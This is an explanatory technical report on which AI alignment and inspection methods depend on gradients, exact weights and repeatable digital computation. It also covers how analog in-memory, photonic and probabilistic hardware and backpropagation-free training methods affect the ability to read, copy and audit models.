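# Which AI alignment methods depend on gradients, exact weights and repeatable digital computation

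## What digital hardware provides, and what other hardware changes

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and checking that they do. Developers train a language model on people's preferences between answers, trace an answer back to its causes inside the model, steer the model's internal state, remove knowledge they consider dangerous, inspect the stored model for tampering, and test how it behaves. Researchers developed nearly all of these methods on digital chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), where every number in a model has an exact value that an engineer can read, change and copy.

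Other hardware computes with physical quantities such as electric current, light or thermal noise. People build it mainly to save energy. Karfakis and Gupta (2026) point out in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* that moving a model's numbers from memory to the arithmetic units can use more energy than the arithmetic itself. They cite system studies that project analog chips to be 40 to 140 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's A100 GPU for models that fit in the chip's memory. But analog chips compute less exactly, so a method that depends on exact numbers may stop working on them. Whether it does depends on the operations it performs, which a very small network can illustrate.

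### A network with three weights

A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions. A weight is a stored number that sets how strongly one unit of the network affects another. For example, a small network might have two inputs, one intermediate unit and one output. Weights of 0.5 and −0.3 connect the inputs to the intermediate unit, and a weight of 2 connects that unit to the output. If the inputs are 1 and 2, the intermediate unit computes 0.5 × 1 + (−0.3) × 2 = −0.1, and the output is 2 × (−0.1) = −0.2.

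That run from input to output is a forward pass. The −0.1 in the middle is an activation, a number the network computes while processing a particular input. Other inputs would give another activation, while the weights stay as they are. (Real networks also pass each activation through a simple nonlinear function, which the example leaves out.)

Suppose the right output was 0.8. Engineers score the mistake with a loss, here the squared error, which is (−0.2 − 0.8)² = 1. To reduce it they need the gradient: the list of how much the loss would change for a small change in each weight, activation or input. The backward pass, or backpropagation, computes the whole list in one sweep from the output back to the input:

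- for the output, 2 × (−0.2 − 0.8) = −2;
- for the last weight, −2 times the activation it multiplied, −0.1, which gives 0.2;
- for the intermediate activation, −2 times the last weight, 2, which gives −4;
- for the first two weights, −4 times their inputs, 1 and 2, which gives −4 and −8;
- for the two inputs, −4 times their weights, which gives −2 and 1.2.

Moving each weight against its gradient by a hundredth of the gradient's size changes the weights to 0.54, −0.22 and 1.998. The output rises to about 0.20, and the loss falls from 1 to 0.36. Training a large model takes a great many such steps.

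For the backward pass, the hardware has to store the activation from the forward pass and send a signal in reverse through the last weight, which must have the same value in both directions. The advantage of the backward pass is speed. An engineer could estimate the first weight's derivative without it by raising the weight to 0.51 and running the network again. The loss drops from 1 to 0.9604, which implies a slope of −3.96, close to the true −4. But this takes one extra run for every weight. Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2021), in *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm*, put the advantage of backpropagation over such estimates at roughly a factor of N for a network with N parameters. A language model with eight billion weights would need eight billion extra runs for a single training step if its derivatives were estimated this way.

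### Eight operations

Alignment methods draw on eight operations, all of which the small network can illustrate.

1. Query outputs: feed in 1 and 2 and observe −0.2.
2. Read activations: observe the −0.1 in the middle.
3. Write activations: replace the −0.1 with 0.4 during a run and let the calculation continue, so that the output becomes 0.8.
4. Run a backward pass.
5. Read weights.
6. Write weights: set the second weight to −0.22 and leave the others untouched.
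7. Repeat a run exactly: obtain a result that is bit-exact, meaning identical in every digit.
8. Copy the model: make a second network that behaves identically.

On digital hardware, a developer who holds the weights can perform all eight operations. Exact repetition takes some care because rounding depends on the order of additions, which GPU software often varies for speed, but software settings can fix that order. An outside customer of a commercial AI service can usually perform only the first operation. Unconventional hardware can put the developer in a similar position, and permission would not help because the machine itself does not support the missing operations.

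The operations also depend on one another. If an engineer overwrites an activation and the output changes, they can attribute the change to the overwriting only because the run would otherwise have produced the same output as before.

### Why a derivative can exist and still be out of reach

A function is differentiable if its output responds to small changes in its input with a definite slope. A device can meet this mathematical definition even when its gradients are impractical to obtain, although people often treat differentiability and access to gradients as the same thing.

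One of the devices Wright and colleagues trained was a suspended metal plate. They drove it with a time-varying force that encoded both the input data and the trainable parameters, and recorded the vibration with a microphone. This amounts to a forward pass. The plate responds smoothly to the force, so its output has a derivative with respect to each parameter. But nothing in the plate computes these derivatives, so an experimenter has to find them some other way.

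Optical circuits have the same difficulty. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) describes an optical network whose intermediate gradients are physically inaccessible. Its developers therefore wrote a digital twin, a differentiable simulation with one simulated part for each physical component, and took the gradients from that. This practice is common. *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (2024), a review by Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, explains that many physical systems offer no straightforward way to extract the gradients of their weights, so researchers use a twin instead.

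A digital twin gives the exact gradient of the simulation, but only an approximate gradient for the device. *Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning* (2026) warns that small mismatches between the two can compound from layer to layer until training becomes unstable. It also notes that researchers have built specialised systems that produce analog gradients by physically sending signals forwards and backwards. A backward pass in hardware is therefore possible, but awkward to build. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) observe in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* that it usually needs dedicated circuits, and that mismatches between those circuits introduce errors into the gradient. Some training rules for physical devices avoid the backward pass.

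A network can also be digital and, strictly speaking, have no useful derivative. This happens when it includes rounding, because rounding a number to the nearest of a few levels produces a staircase function, whose slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the steps. Engineers who train such a network in software treat the staircase as a straight ramp during the backward pass, and this usually works.

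### Multiplying inside the memory

Analog in-memory computing stores each weight as an electrical conductance, a measure of how easily current passes through a memory cell, and does the arithmetic in the memory itself. As Karfakis and Gupta describe, a digital-to-analog converter turns each input number into a signal, such as a voltage, on one row of a grid of cells. The current through a cell equals its conductance times the voltage, so each cell performs one multiplication. The currents in each column add up, and an analog-to-digital converter at the end of the column turns the sum back into a number. The grid therefore multiplies a list of inputs by a whole table of weights in one step, without moving the weights.

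The first layer of the small network fits on such a grid. Conductance cannot be negative, so designers put negative weights on separate cells and subtract their currents. *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* (Rasch, Mackin and colleagues, 2023) uses this arrangement in its model of an analog array. For example, a conductance of 25 microsiemens can represent the weight 0.5, and 15 microsiemens on the subtracting side can represent −0.3. If the inputs 1 and 2 are applied as 0.1 and 0.2 volts, the currents are 2.5 and 3.0 microamperes. Subtracting the second from the first gives −0.5 microamperes, which scales back to −0.1, the exact answer.

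Real arrays give slightly inexact results, in part because of their converters. A 6-bit converter that spans −1 to 1 has 64 levels, 1/32 apart, so it returns −0.094 in place of −0.1. A wider range makes the steps coarser, while a narrower one cuts off large values. Large weight matrices do not fit on one array, so designers split them into tiles. Converters round each tile's partial result separately before digital logic adds the results together.

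The cells add errors of their own. Much of the research concerns phase-change memory, in which electric pulses set the balance between crystalline and disordered material in each cell. *Bayes2IMC* (2024) distinguishes three effects in it:

- Programming noise is the gap between the intended conductance and the one that results from writing, and comes from randomness in how the material crystallises.
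- Read noise is fluctuation from one reading to the next, and is smaller.
- Drift is the slow fall in conductance after writing, as the disordered part of the material relaxes.

Programming noise stays fixed until the next write, so each chip holds a model slightly different from the one its developers intended and from those on other chips. Read noise changes on every run, which rules out bit-exact repetition. Because of drift, the model in use next month will differ slightly from the one an auditor examined today.

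In *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters*, Li, Ferro and colleagues (2024) inject random errors of 6.7% into the weights of simulated phase-change arrays. They stress that this figure is an adjustable setting that approximates a more detailed device model, not a physical constant. In the example, an independent error of 6.7% of the largest weight gives each weight's error a standard deviation of 0.0335. The second input is 2, which doubles the error from its weight, so the layer's result has a standard deviation of 0.0335 × √(1² + 2²), or about 0.075. Since the exact answer is −0.1, the noisy answer has the wrong sign about one time in eleven.

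The error in this example is larger relative to the result than in most cases, because the two products, 0.5 and −0.6, nearly cancel. Rasch and colleagues at IBM used an array model they had calibrated on phase-change hardware and found a typical error of about 15% of the result, comparable to digital arithmetic with roughly four bits of precision.

Noise also makes it harder to estimate a derivative by the slow method of changing one weight and measuring the effect. Raising the first weight by 0.01 shifts the intermediate activation by 0.01, far less than the noise of 0.075. If the device drew fresh noise of that size on every run, an experimenter would have to average about 450 runs at each setting before the shift was twice the standard deviation of the measured difference. The real count would be lower, because only read noise changes between runs, and it is the smaller part of the total.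 Averaging does not reduce programming noise, which is the same in every run. Every experiment on a noisy chip has a noise floor, which is the smallest effect that a given number of measurements can distinguish from random variation.

Drift has a simple law. For phase-change cells, *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2019) gives it as

G(t) = G(t₀) × (t/t₀)^(−ν),

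where G(t₀) is the conductance at some time t₀ after writing and ν is an exponent that depends on the device and its state. Take ν = 0.05 for illustration. A cell then loses 30% of its conductance between the first minute and the end of the first day, and only another 18 percentage points by the end of the first year. If all cells drifted alike, one correction factor on the output would undo the damage, and engineers do apply such a factor. It cannot repair differences between cells. Let the cell for 0.5 drift with an exponent of 0.05 and the cell for −0.3 with 0.06. After a day, and after a correction that restores the total conductance, the layer gives −0.06 where it should give −0.1.

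In models of practical size, the losses range from slight to severe. Rasch and colleagues mapped eleven networks onto their simulated arrays without retraining the weights. The error rate of ResNet-50, an image classifier, rose from 23.9% to 32.5% after one simulated hour and 38.2% after a simulated year. The error rate of BERT-base, a language model, rose less, from 14.6% to 16.0% and then 18.4%. Karfakis and Gupta simulated a different kind of cell, resistive memory, with 6-bit converters. The average score of Phi-4, a language model, fell from 74.4% to 27.0% one day after programming. Laying the weights out differently on the arrays brought it back to 72.2% without retraining.

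All of these figures come from partly calibrated simulations. The 2019 work on phase-change memory stored a network's weights on a real chip but did the arithmetic digitally. Researchers programmed the weights into the chip, read the conductances back over a day, and gave the readings to software that ran the network. The procedure also shows that an engineer can read the weights of such a chip, though the measurements contain noise.

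### What stays digital in a hybrid chip

No design in this literature is analog from end to end. Attention, the step in which a language model relates each word to the words before it, multiplies numbers that the model has only just computed. Analog cells suit weights that stay in place, so Karfakis and Gupta leave the attention products to digital circuits, as do Li and colleagues. Some designs do use analog arrays for part of attention. *ROMER* (2026), for example, describes storing the cached keys and values, the earlier results that attention looks up, as conductances in these arrays. Karfakis and Gupta also keep the first and last layers digital, while Li and colleagues put the final output layer of MobileBERT, a small language model, on analog tiles, which then hold about 81% of its parameters.

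This division of labour determines what an engineer can see. Inside a tile the signal is only current, but at the tile's edge it becomes digital numbers, which are added up to give the activations. If a chip exposed the activations, an engineer could read them and overwrite them on their way to the next tile, much as on a GPU, with some rounding and noise. The architecture allows this access, but a manufacturer has to provide it.

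Karfakis and Gupta propose a correction that applies a fixed rotation to the weights and activations before they reach the array, then reverses it in digital logic. Someone reading the converters directly would find each number spread over many channels and would have to reverse the rotation to recover it.

Converters between analog and digital signals take up chip area and energy. In accelerators for multilayer networks, they can use more than the analog computation itself, a problem Ulmann and colleagues call the "ADC wall". Their ideal accelerator would keep activations analog through all the layers and digitise only the final output. This would save energy, but it would remove the points at which engineers can now read and write activations. The chip would also have to tolerate noise building up over many layers. Ulmann and colleagues present this design as a research goal.

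### Processors that use light or randomness

Photonic processors multiply with light. In one family of designs, light passes through a mesh of interferometers, small components that split and recombine beams, and the settings of those components serve as weights. Other designs encode numbers as brightness and calculate with lenses. Detectors at the end turn the light into electrical signals, so these processors also have a digital output stage where activations may be readable. Their errors have different sources, including detection noise, misalignment and imperfect fabrication, which Momeni and colleagues list among the things that simulations tend to miss. *A New Kind of Computer* (2025), from the American company Lightmatter, states that the energy needed for photonic computation grows exponentially with the precision required.

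Probabilistic processors use randomness to compute. The American start-up Extropic builds them from pbits, small circuits that turn the thermal noise of ordinary transistors into a random 0 or 1 with a programmable probability. Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) describes a chip called Z1 with 269,568 pbits, each of which connects to sixteen neighbours. The neighbours' values change a pbit's probability of being 1, and the chip repeatedly updates its pbits in groups until the overall pattern follows the probability distribution that the connections define.

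Runs on such a chip should be compared by their averages over many samples rather than bit by bit. These averages are stable, and their noise is predictable. For a pbit with even odds, the average of 100 independent samples has a standard deviation of 0.05, and halving that takes 400 samples. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) uses this approach to run networks that resemble ordinary language models. Averages of pbits serve as activations, the weights have 4 bits, and a conventional programmable chip on the same board handles the operations that Z1 cannot perform.

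### Three cases

How many of the alignment methods built for digital hardware still work on other hardware depends more on where the model came from and what digital record of it exists than on whether the chip uses electric current or light. The possibilities fall into three cases.

In the first, engineers train a model digitally, then run it on analog hardware and keep a digital master copy, an exact record of the weights used to program the device. They can still perform all eight operations on the master copy, but the results describe that copy, and the chip in use is a noisy, ageing version of it.

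The second case is an analog base with a digital adapter. Li and colleagues program a model's weights into analog tiles once and make all later changes in a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra trainable weights in digital circuits. Digital logic adds the adapter's output to that of the tiles. For MobileBERT, they used one analog base of 20.4 million weights and eight adapters of 1.6 million each, one per task. For Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, the adapter was about 0.52% of the total. During training they kept clean digital master weights and computed gradients through a simulation of the noisy tiles, so their version of this case also includes a master copy. All of these results come from simulation.

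In the third case, engineers train the model on the physical device itself, and no digital master copy exists. The finished model can then depend partly on the quirks of that device. An engineer may be able to measure the conductances, but programming them into a second chip would reproduce the weights only approximately and would not reproduce the first device's quirks.

| Operation | Trained digitally, run on analog hardware | Analog base, digital adapter | Trained in place |
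|---|---|---|---|
| Query outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read activations | Exactly on the master copy; with noise at the chip's converters | With noise at the converters; exactly inside the adapter, given its inputs | With noise, where converters exist |
| Write activations | Exactly on the master copy; at the chip's converters | At the converters | Where converters exist |
| Run a backward pass | On the master copy | Through a simulation of the base | Through a digital twin or special circuits |
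| Read weights | Exactly, from the master copy | Exactly for the adapter; by measurement for the base, unless a master copy exists | By measurement |
| Write weights | Exactly on the master copy; approximately on the chip | Exactly for the adapter; approximately for the base | Approximately |
| Repeat a run exactly | On the master copy only | Only on a digital version of the whole model | No |
| Copy the model | Master copy exactly; chips approximately | Adapter exactly; base approximately | Approximately at best |

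The entries are inferences from how the hardware works, and the details of a chip could change some of them.

Specialists disagree about how sharply the first case differs from the third. Ulmann and colleagues hold that engineers cannot train a network once and copy its weights from one analog device to another, but must train it, or at least fine-tune it, on the system that will run it. They connect this with "mortal computation", in which a learned solution does not outlive its hardware, and which some people hope would make AI safer. Rasch and colleagues reached a milder conclusion after retraining each network once, using generic noise and no information about any individual chip, so that the result would suit many chips. Five of their eleven networks stayed within 1% of digital accuracy after an hour or more of simulated drift. Karfakis and Gupta recovered most of the accuracy without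 retraining.

This evidence suggests that the claim of Ulmann and colleagues is too strong for models that start from a digital master copy, though simulated chips vary only in the ways the simulation's designers thought to include. The evidence also covers only accuracy, and two chips can score equally well on a benchmark but disagree on individual answers. The claim is much more plausible for devices trained in place, because a copy can be made only from the device itself.

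### What companies were selling in late 2026

Most public information about commercial hardware of this kind comes from the companies that make it, and the speed and energy figures below are their claims. Five examples show the range.

Q.ANT, a German company, makes photonic processors that work alongside ordinary chips in a server. It announced its first commercial orders in May 2026. In June, according to a company release, *Q.ANT Runs Generative AI On Photonic Hardware* (Photonics Online), its processor ran an image-generating diffusion model and TiRex, a commercial forecasting model, with what the release calls "production-tuned weights". Independent developers had earlier compiled an object-detection model for the hardware from PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks. In November, according to *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+* (Photonics Online), the company paired a newer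 processor with an AMD GPU to run a language model. In that model, an optical Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies, replaced an attention layer, which is usually kept digital. Q.ANT plans to sell systems that combine its two latest processors in the second half of 2027.

Lumai, an Oxford company, encodes numbers as light intensity and computes with lenses. Its hardware is designed for prefill, when a language model processes the whole prompt, and leaves decoding, when the model produces its answer piece by piece, to silicon chips. *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology*, a 3 November release in Photonics Online, announced that ARIA, a British public research funder, would install Lumai's servers in a test laboratory. Lumai says its technology could cut data-centre power use by 90%. The laboratory is meant to test such claims openly, so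 its results would be better evidence than the release.

EnCharge, an American company, computes with electric charge on capacitors. *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2* (Peddie, 2026) lists its EN100 chip at more than 200 trillion operations per second for about 8.25 watts. Peddie found no published shipment figures, prices or benchmarks and treats the chip as not yet in volume production. The chip has 32 gigabytes of conventional memory, and Peddie's speed estimates assume that the weights may stream from it. If they do, the stored weights are digital and do not drift, and analog errors arise only in the arithmetic.

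TetraMem, by contrast, keeps weights in the analog cells. In May 2026 it announced the MLX200, a 22-nanometre chip with resistive memory. The chip had passed its first tests in silicon, and evaluation kits were due in the second half of the year. In October the company finished designing a successor, the MLX300, and sent it for manufacture. According to RRAM-Info's *Tetramem*, the MLX300 can hold up to 64 million 4-bit weights, and TetraMem intends it for audio, vision and small language models. Storing the weights of the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 would take 125 MLX300 chips.

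Extropic has shipped a desktop test platform with a few pbits to early users. It has finished designing Z1 and plans to offer early access to Z1 systems in 2027. The company estimates that its Z1T models would use less than a hundredth of the energy they need on a GPU, but the estimate is for systems that customers cannot yet buy.

All five appear to belong to the first case. Q.ANT, Lumai and EnCharge present their hardware as a faster or cheaper way to run models that are already trained, and TetraMem's chips are also for running trained models. Extropic has published the weights of one of its larger Z1T models, so a digital master copy of that model exists. None of the announcements describes a product that trains a large model in place, and Li and colleagues have only simulated their adapter design. For the near future, then, alignment work on commercial analog hardware mostly means working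 on a master copy and measuring how far the chip departs from it.

Even that may affect few models for some time. Lightmatter has built a photonic processor that, by its own account, runs ResNet and BERT without modification at close to the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic. But the company begins its description by saying that the problem to solve today is "interconnecting millions of chips", and that it is fully committed to solving it. Using light only to carry data between digital chips does not change any of the eight operations.

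## Training a network when no backward pass is available

The analog and photonic chips on sale in late 2026 run models that engineers have already trained digitally. Training the device itself is harder because few devices can send a gradient backwards through their own physics. Researchers have found several substitutes for the backward pass, and some rely on a digital computer much more than others.

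Training can work with an inexact estimate of the gradient. Let g be the true gradient and u the estimate. A small step of size η against u changes the loss by about −η(g·u), where g·u is the sum of the products of matching entries. If that sum is positive, the loss falls. The network with three weights had the gradient (−4, −8, 0.2). The estimate (−1, −1, −1) gives g·u = 4 + 8 − 0.2 = 11.8, so a small enough step against it lowers the loss, although its third sign is wrong.

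Inspecting a model requires a more accurate signal than training it does, because someone who wants to know which weight or activation produced an answer needs each entry in the signal to be right. A device can therefore learn well from signals that would mislead someone inspecting it.

### Training wholly in a digital twin

The simplest approach, which is quick and repeatable, is to train in a digital twin and copy the finished settings to the device. Momeni and colleagues note in their review that a rough model with random noise added to the forward pass is often good enough for hardware without strong nonlinearities or defects. Rasch and colleagues relied on this when they retrained their simulated phase-change networks with generic noise.

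The approach can fail when the physics is more complicated. Wright and colleagues built a five-layer network from laser pulses passing through a crystal that doubles their frequency. Part of each pulse's spectrum carried the data and part carried the trainable settings, and each layer's output spectrum became the input to the next. The network had about 250 physical parameters and had to tell seven spoken vowels apart. The twin matched the device closely and included its noise, but settings trained in the twin reached at most about 40% accuracy on the device, compared with 14% for guessing.

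Errors in a twin accumulate because each simulated layer takes its input from the one before. If each layer adds a 5% overestimate, the fifth layer's output is 28% too large, since 1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28. The twin then computes the loss and all the gradients for a state that the device is never in. Training increases the error, because each update fits the settings to the twin and nothing corrects them against the real device.

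Accurate digital twins also require a lot of computation. Simulating continuous physics means dividing it into a fine grid, and the computation needed can grow exponentially with the size of the device, according to Momeni and colleagues.

An inspector who has the twin, a simulation of the device, can compute a gradient for any question. In the vowel experiment, though, that gradient would have explained only the simulation's answers, because the device behaved differently.

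### Physics-aware training

Wright and colleagues solved the problem by moving the forward pass to the device. Each step of their method, physics-aware training, goes as follows:

1. The device processes an input with its current settings, and the experimenter records the output of every layer.
2. A computer compares the final output with the right answer and calculates the loss.
3. The twin supplies the slope of each layer at the recorded values, and the computer runs a backward pass through these slopes.
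4. The experimenter changes the device's settings accordingly.

For one layer, the estimate is u = Jᵀ(∂L/∂y), where y is the measured output and J is the twin's table of how much each output changes with each setting. The 28% error in the example disappears because measured values replace simulated ones at every layer. Errors in the twin's slopes still multiply during the backward pass, so a deep network needs a better twin than a shallow one. But the loss is always the device's real loss, so an update that fails to help will show up in the next measurement.

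With the same twin and optical device, accuracy on the vowels rose from about 40% to 93%. Wright and colleagues also trained three devices on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The vibrating metal plate reached 87%, a transistor circuit 93%, and the optical device, combined with digital layers, 97%. Small digital networks trained by backpropagation routinely exceed 98%.

When the experimenters removed the plate from the calculation and kept only the digital rescaling around it, accuracy was no better than guessing, so the classification depended on the plate. But the 87% accuracy with the plate is about what a simple linear classifier achieves. In the optical network, the digital layers alone reached about 90%.

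These were small, real devices. The review by Momeni and colleagues describes a physics-aware optical network with 10,000 parameters. Its digital twin combined a simulation of light waves with corrections learned from measurements. Training can also be slow if the device's settings take time to change.

After physics-aware training, an inspector can still get a usable gradient if someone keeps the twin and the device's layers can still be measured. The inspector can run the same procedure with another quantity, such as the strength of one particular answer, in place of the training loss. Successful training proves only that g·u was usually positive, so the gradient's individual entries need a separate check. The inspector could change a few settings one at a time on the device and compare the measured effects with the twin's slopes.

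### Feedback alignment

A backward pass must send errors backward through the network's own weights. Feedback alignment instead sends them through fixed random weights, which are easier to build. In the rules below, δₗ is the error signal at layer l, W the forward weights, B a fixed random matrix, e the error at the output, and f′(aₗ) the slope of the layer's nonlinear function. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

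- Backpropagation: δₗ = (Wₗ₊₁ᵀ δₗ₊₁) ⊙ f′(aₗ)
- Feedback alignment: δₗ = (Bₗ δₗ₊₁) ⊙ f′(aₗ)
- Direct feedback alignment: δₗ = (Bₗ e) ⊙ f′(aₗ)

All three then change each weight by −η times the error signal at its output times the activation at its input. The direct version sends the network's output error to every layer at once, so each layer's error signal can be computed without first computing the next layer's.

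In the small network, backpropagation multiplied the output's −2 by the last weight, 2, to get −4. If the random feedback weight is 0.7, the result is −1.4, and the first two weights receive −1.4 and −2.8 instead of the true gradient, −4 and −8. These values are too small but have the right sign. A feedback weight of −0.7 would reverse both signs, and the first layer would at first move in the wrong direction. Training usually corrects this, because the changes in the first layer alter the activation in a way that pushes the last weight towards the sign of its feedback weight. The forward and feedback weights become aligned, which gives the method its name.

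The rule still uses each layer's activations and the slope of its nonlinear function. Momeni and colleagues report that few people have built physical versions for this reason. One variant replaces the unknown slope with another function that correlates with it.

The largest experiment used light only for the feedback. Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*, trained a digital language model with 1.07 billion parameters on film dialogue. They rounded each entry of the error vector to −1, 0 or 1 and used tiny mirrors to imprint the result on a laser beam. The beam passed through a scattering material that acted as a huge fixed random matrix, and a camera recorded the output. About 330 million parameters received this optical signal directly. Ordinary backpropagation trained the last block and carried the optical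 signal within each of the other blocks.

The optically trained model learned more slowly than the same model trained by backpropagation, taking about 20 hours instead of 2. Its context was only 24 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. It learned the format of a film script, but its dialogue lacked logical connections. The same equipment did better on a climate task with much larger inputs, where a vision model with 134 million parameters performed almost as well as its backpropagation-trained counterpart. Wang and colleagues also trained a fully connected network with 1.3 billion parameters that outperformed its counterpart, but they attribute this partly to training settings chosen for the optical method.

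Because the forward model in these experiments is digital, an inspector can ignore the optical equipment and run an ordinary backward pass. If the network were itself physical, the inspector would have only the local error signals produced by random feedback. These are good enough for learning, but their entries could have the wrong size or sign wherever the forward and feedback weights had not aligned.

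### Forward-forward learning

Forward-forward learning, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, gives each layer an objective of its own. Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2023), in *Backpropagation-free Training of Deep Physical Neural Networks*, adapted it to physical devices. They sent each example through the device twice, once with its correct label attached to the input and once with a wrong label. A layer's "goodness" G is the sum of its squared outputs, and the layer adjusts its weights to reduce

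L = log(1 + exp(−k(G_correct − G_wrong))),

where k is a scale factor. With k = 1, a goodness that is higher by 2 for the correct label gives a loss of 0.13, and one that is lower by 2 gives 2.13. To classify a new example, the experimenter tries every label and picks the one with the highest total goodness.

In one experiment, loudspeakers sent sound into a cavity containing nonlinear scatterers, and the microphone readings were multiplied by a trainable matrix. Two such layers recognised vowels in new examples with 94.23% accuracy, close to a simulated baseline with ideal backpropagation. Training only in a digital twin reached about 60%. A microwave version with three layers reached about 96%, but the experimenters trained and tested it on a digital model fitted to 50,000 measurements of the cavity.

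In these experiments, all the learning took place in the matrices, not the cavity, and a digital computer calculated the updates. *Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning* raises this objection and proposes a method, FFzero, that removes the remaining gradients. Each layer has a fixed target direction for each class, with the targets as far apart as possible. The goodness of a class is the cosine of the angle between the layer's output and that class's target. To train a layer, FFzero changes all its weights slightly in a random direction, measures the goodness, and repeats the measurement with the opposite change. It trains the layers one after another, and at the end they vote on the answer.

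Both versions give each layer a local error signal, but no gradient connects the layers. An inspector can see how strongly each layer favours each label, and this is easy to read in FFzero because outputs gather around the target for their class. But the training rule does not show how an activation in the second layer affects the tenth. The version with labels in the input would also be poorly suited to language models, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens it would need 100,000 passes to choose the next token.

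### Equilibrium propagation and contrastive learning

Some physical systems settle into a state that minimises a quantity such as energy. A network of resistors, for instance, settles into the voltages that dissipate the least power. Equilibrium propagation obtains a gradient by letting such a system settle twice.

Let E be the energy, which depends on the weights θ, the input and the system's state, and let C be the cost of a wrong output. The experimenter adds a small multiple of the cost, so that the system minimises F = E + βC, and lets it settle once with β positive and once with β negative. In the first state the outputs lie slightly closer to the right answer, and in the second slightly further away. The gradient is then approximately

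[∂F/∂θ (settled with +β) − ∂F/∂θ (settled with −β)] / (2β).

For each weight, ∂F/∂θ usually depends only on quantities next to that weight. The system's own physics spreads the influence of the output through the network, so nobody has to build a separate path for errors. As β shrinks, the estimate approaches the exact gradient, but the difference between the two states also shrinks and can fall below the noise floor on a noisy device.

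Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) showed in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* that equilibrium propagation can work at a useful scale. On ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, their ten-layer network left the right category out of its top five guesses for 13.23% of test images, compared with 12.2% with backpropagation. They ran the network on GPUs and say it is unclear whether hardware could efficiently carry out the settling it requires. Networks trained on real devices have been far smaller. Momeni and colleagues report in their review that a D-Wave machine, built to find low-energy arrangements of binary units, learned MNIST as accurately as software, but needed external memory to store one settled state while it produced the other.

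A close relative, contrastive local learning, works in circuits made entirely of transistors. Pandey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits*, compare a free state with a "clamped" state, in which they hold the outputs at voltages slightly closer to the target. The gate voltage of each transistor, which sets how well it conducts, serves as its weight and changes by

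ΔV = −γ[(voltage drop when clamped)² − (voltage drop when free)²],

where γ is the learning rate. Suppose the drop across a transistor is 0.20 volts in the free state and 0.22 in the clamped state. The squares differ by 0.0084, so with γ = 1 the gate voltage falls by 8.4 millivolts. The transistor then conducts less well, which favours the larger drop that the clamped state called for.

The largest such circuit that anyone had built when the paper appeared, in November 2026, had 32 transistors. Pandey and colleagues used detailed circuit simulations to go further:

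- With 147 transistors, a circuit classified 69 of 71 radar signals correctly, or 97.2%. Published results for the same data include 87.5% for a linear classifier.
- With 1,247 transistors, a circuit recognised 98.06% of small images of digits, against about 96% for linear classifiers.
- With 13,664 transistors, a circuit generated sentences about quantum mechanics from a vocabulary of 122 tokens. At the most cautious setting every sentence was grammatical, and 57.2% did not appear in the training text.

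None of these comparisons trains the same circuit by backpropagation, so they do not show how much the local rule reduces accuracy. The language circuit also has only a single layer of transistors between input and output, and it received token representations from SciBERT, a digital language model. Noise does not seem to be the main obstacle, since accuracy on the digits stayed near 90% with read errors of up to about 30 millivolts on inputs between 0 and 1 volt.

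How much an inspector can learn about the gradient depends on how the experimenter disturbs the outputs. Adding βC to the energy works for any smooth cost, so an inspector could choose a cost that represents one suspicious answer and measure how every weight affects it. This gives a usable, approximate gradient from the device itself, without a twin. Clamping, which holds the outputs at fixed voltages, gives less information. Kerjan and colleagues point out that updates from clamping generally do not follow the gradient of any cost function, and in their tests clamping did clearly worse on a reduced version of ImageNet. Pandey and colleagues choose their clamped voltages to suit a particular loss, which may help, but it is safer to treat their rule as a local error signal than as a gradient.

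Their circuits can, however, be inspected by finding how sensitive each output is to each pixel, as the same simulations did. Ink in the top bar and the lower-right tail raised the output for the digit 3, while ink on the left side lowered it. An engineer could measure these sensitivities on a physical circuit by varying the 64 inputs one at a time.

Momeni and colleagues describe a more radical proposal, Hamiltonian echo backpropagation. A wave carrying the data and a wave carrying the parameters pass through a material together. After an error signal is added, both waves travel back through the material, and the parameter wave returns with the parameters already updated. The update follows the gradient, but no one ever measures the gradient, so an inspector would have less to examine.

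### Zeroth-order methods

Zeroth-order methods treat the device as a black box. The experimenter changes all d weights at once along a random direction z, measures the loss, repeats the measurement with the opposite change, and forms the two-point estimate

ĝ = [L(θ + εz) − L(θ − εz)] / (2ε) × z,

where ε is the size of the change. For small ε the fraction equals g·z, the slope of the loss along z. For the small network, take z = (1, −1, 0.5). The slope is −4 + 8 + 0.1 = 4.1, so the estimate is (4.1, −4.1, 2.05), while the true gradient is (−4, −8, 0.2). The first entry has the wrong sign and the third is ten times too large. But g·ĝ equals the slope squared, which is never negative, so a small enough step does not raise the loss.

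If the entries of z are independent standard Gaussian numbers, the estimate is right on average, because zᵢzⱼ averages 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. Its typical size is a different matter. Rotate the axes so that g points along the first one. Then

|ĝ|² = |g|² × z₁² × (z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d²).

The average of z₁⁴ is 3, and each of the other d − 1 products averages 1, so the mean squared size of the estimate is (d + 2)|g|². With three weights, that is five times the squared size of the true gradient. With eight billion, it is about eight billion times, so nearly all of a single estimate is random error. Averaging over many directions reduces the error, but shrinking it to the size of the gradient takes d + 1 directions, or 2(d + 1) runs, which is at least as many runs as changing the weights one by one.

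Training can still work with poor gradient estimates if it takes smaller steps. If the loss curves equally in every direction, the steps must be about d times smaller, where d is the number of parameters being perturbed. They don't need to shrink as much if the loss curves in only a few directions, which gives some hope for using evolution strategies on language models. Perturbing only a small adapter on an analog base model would also reduce d.

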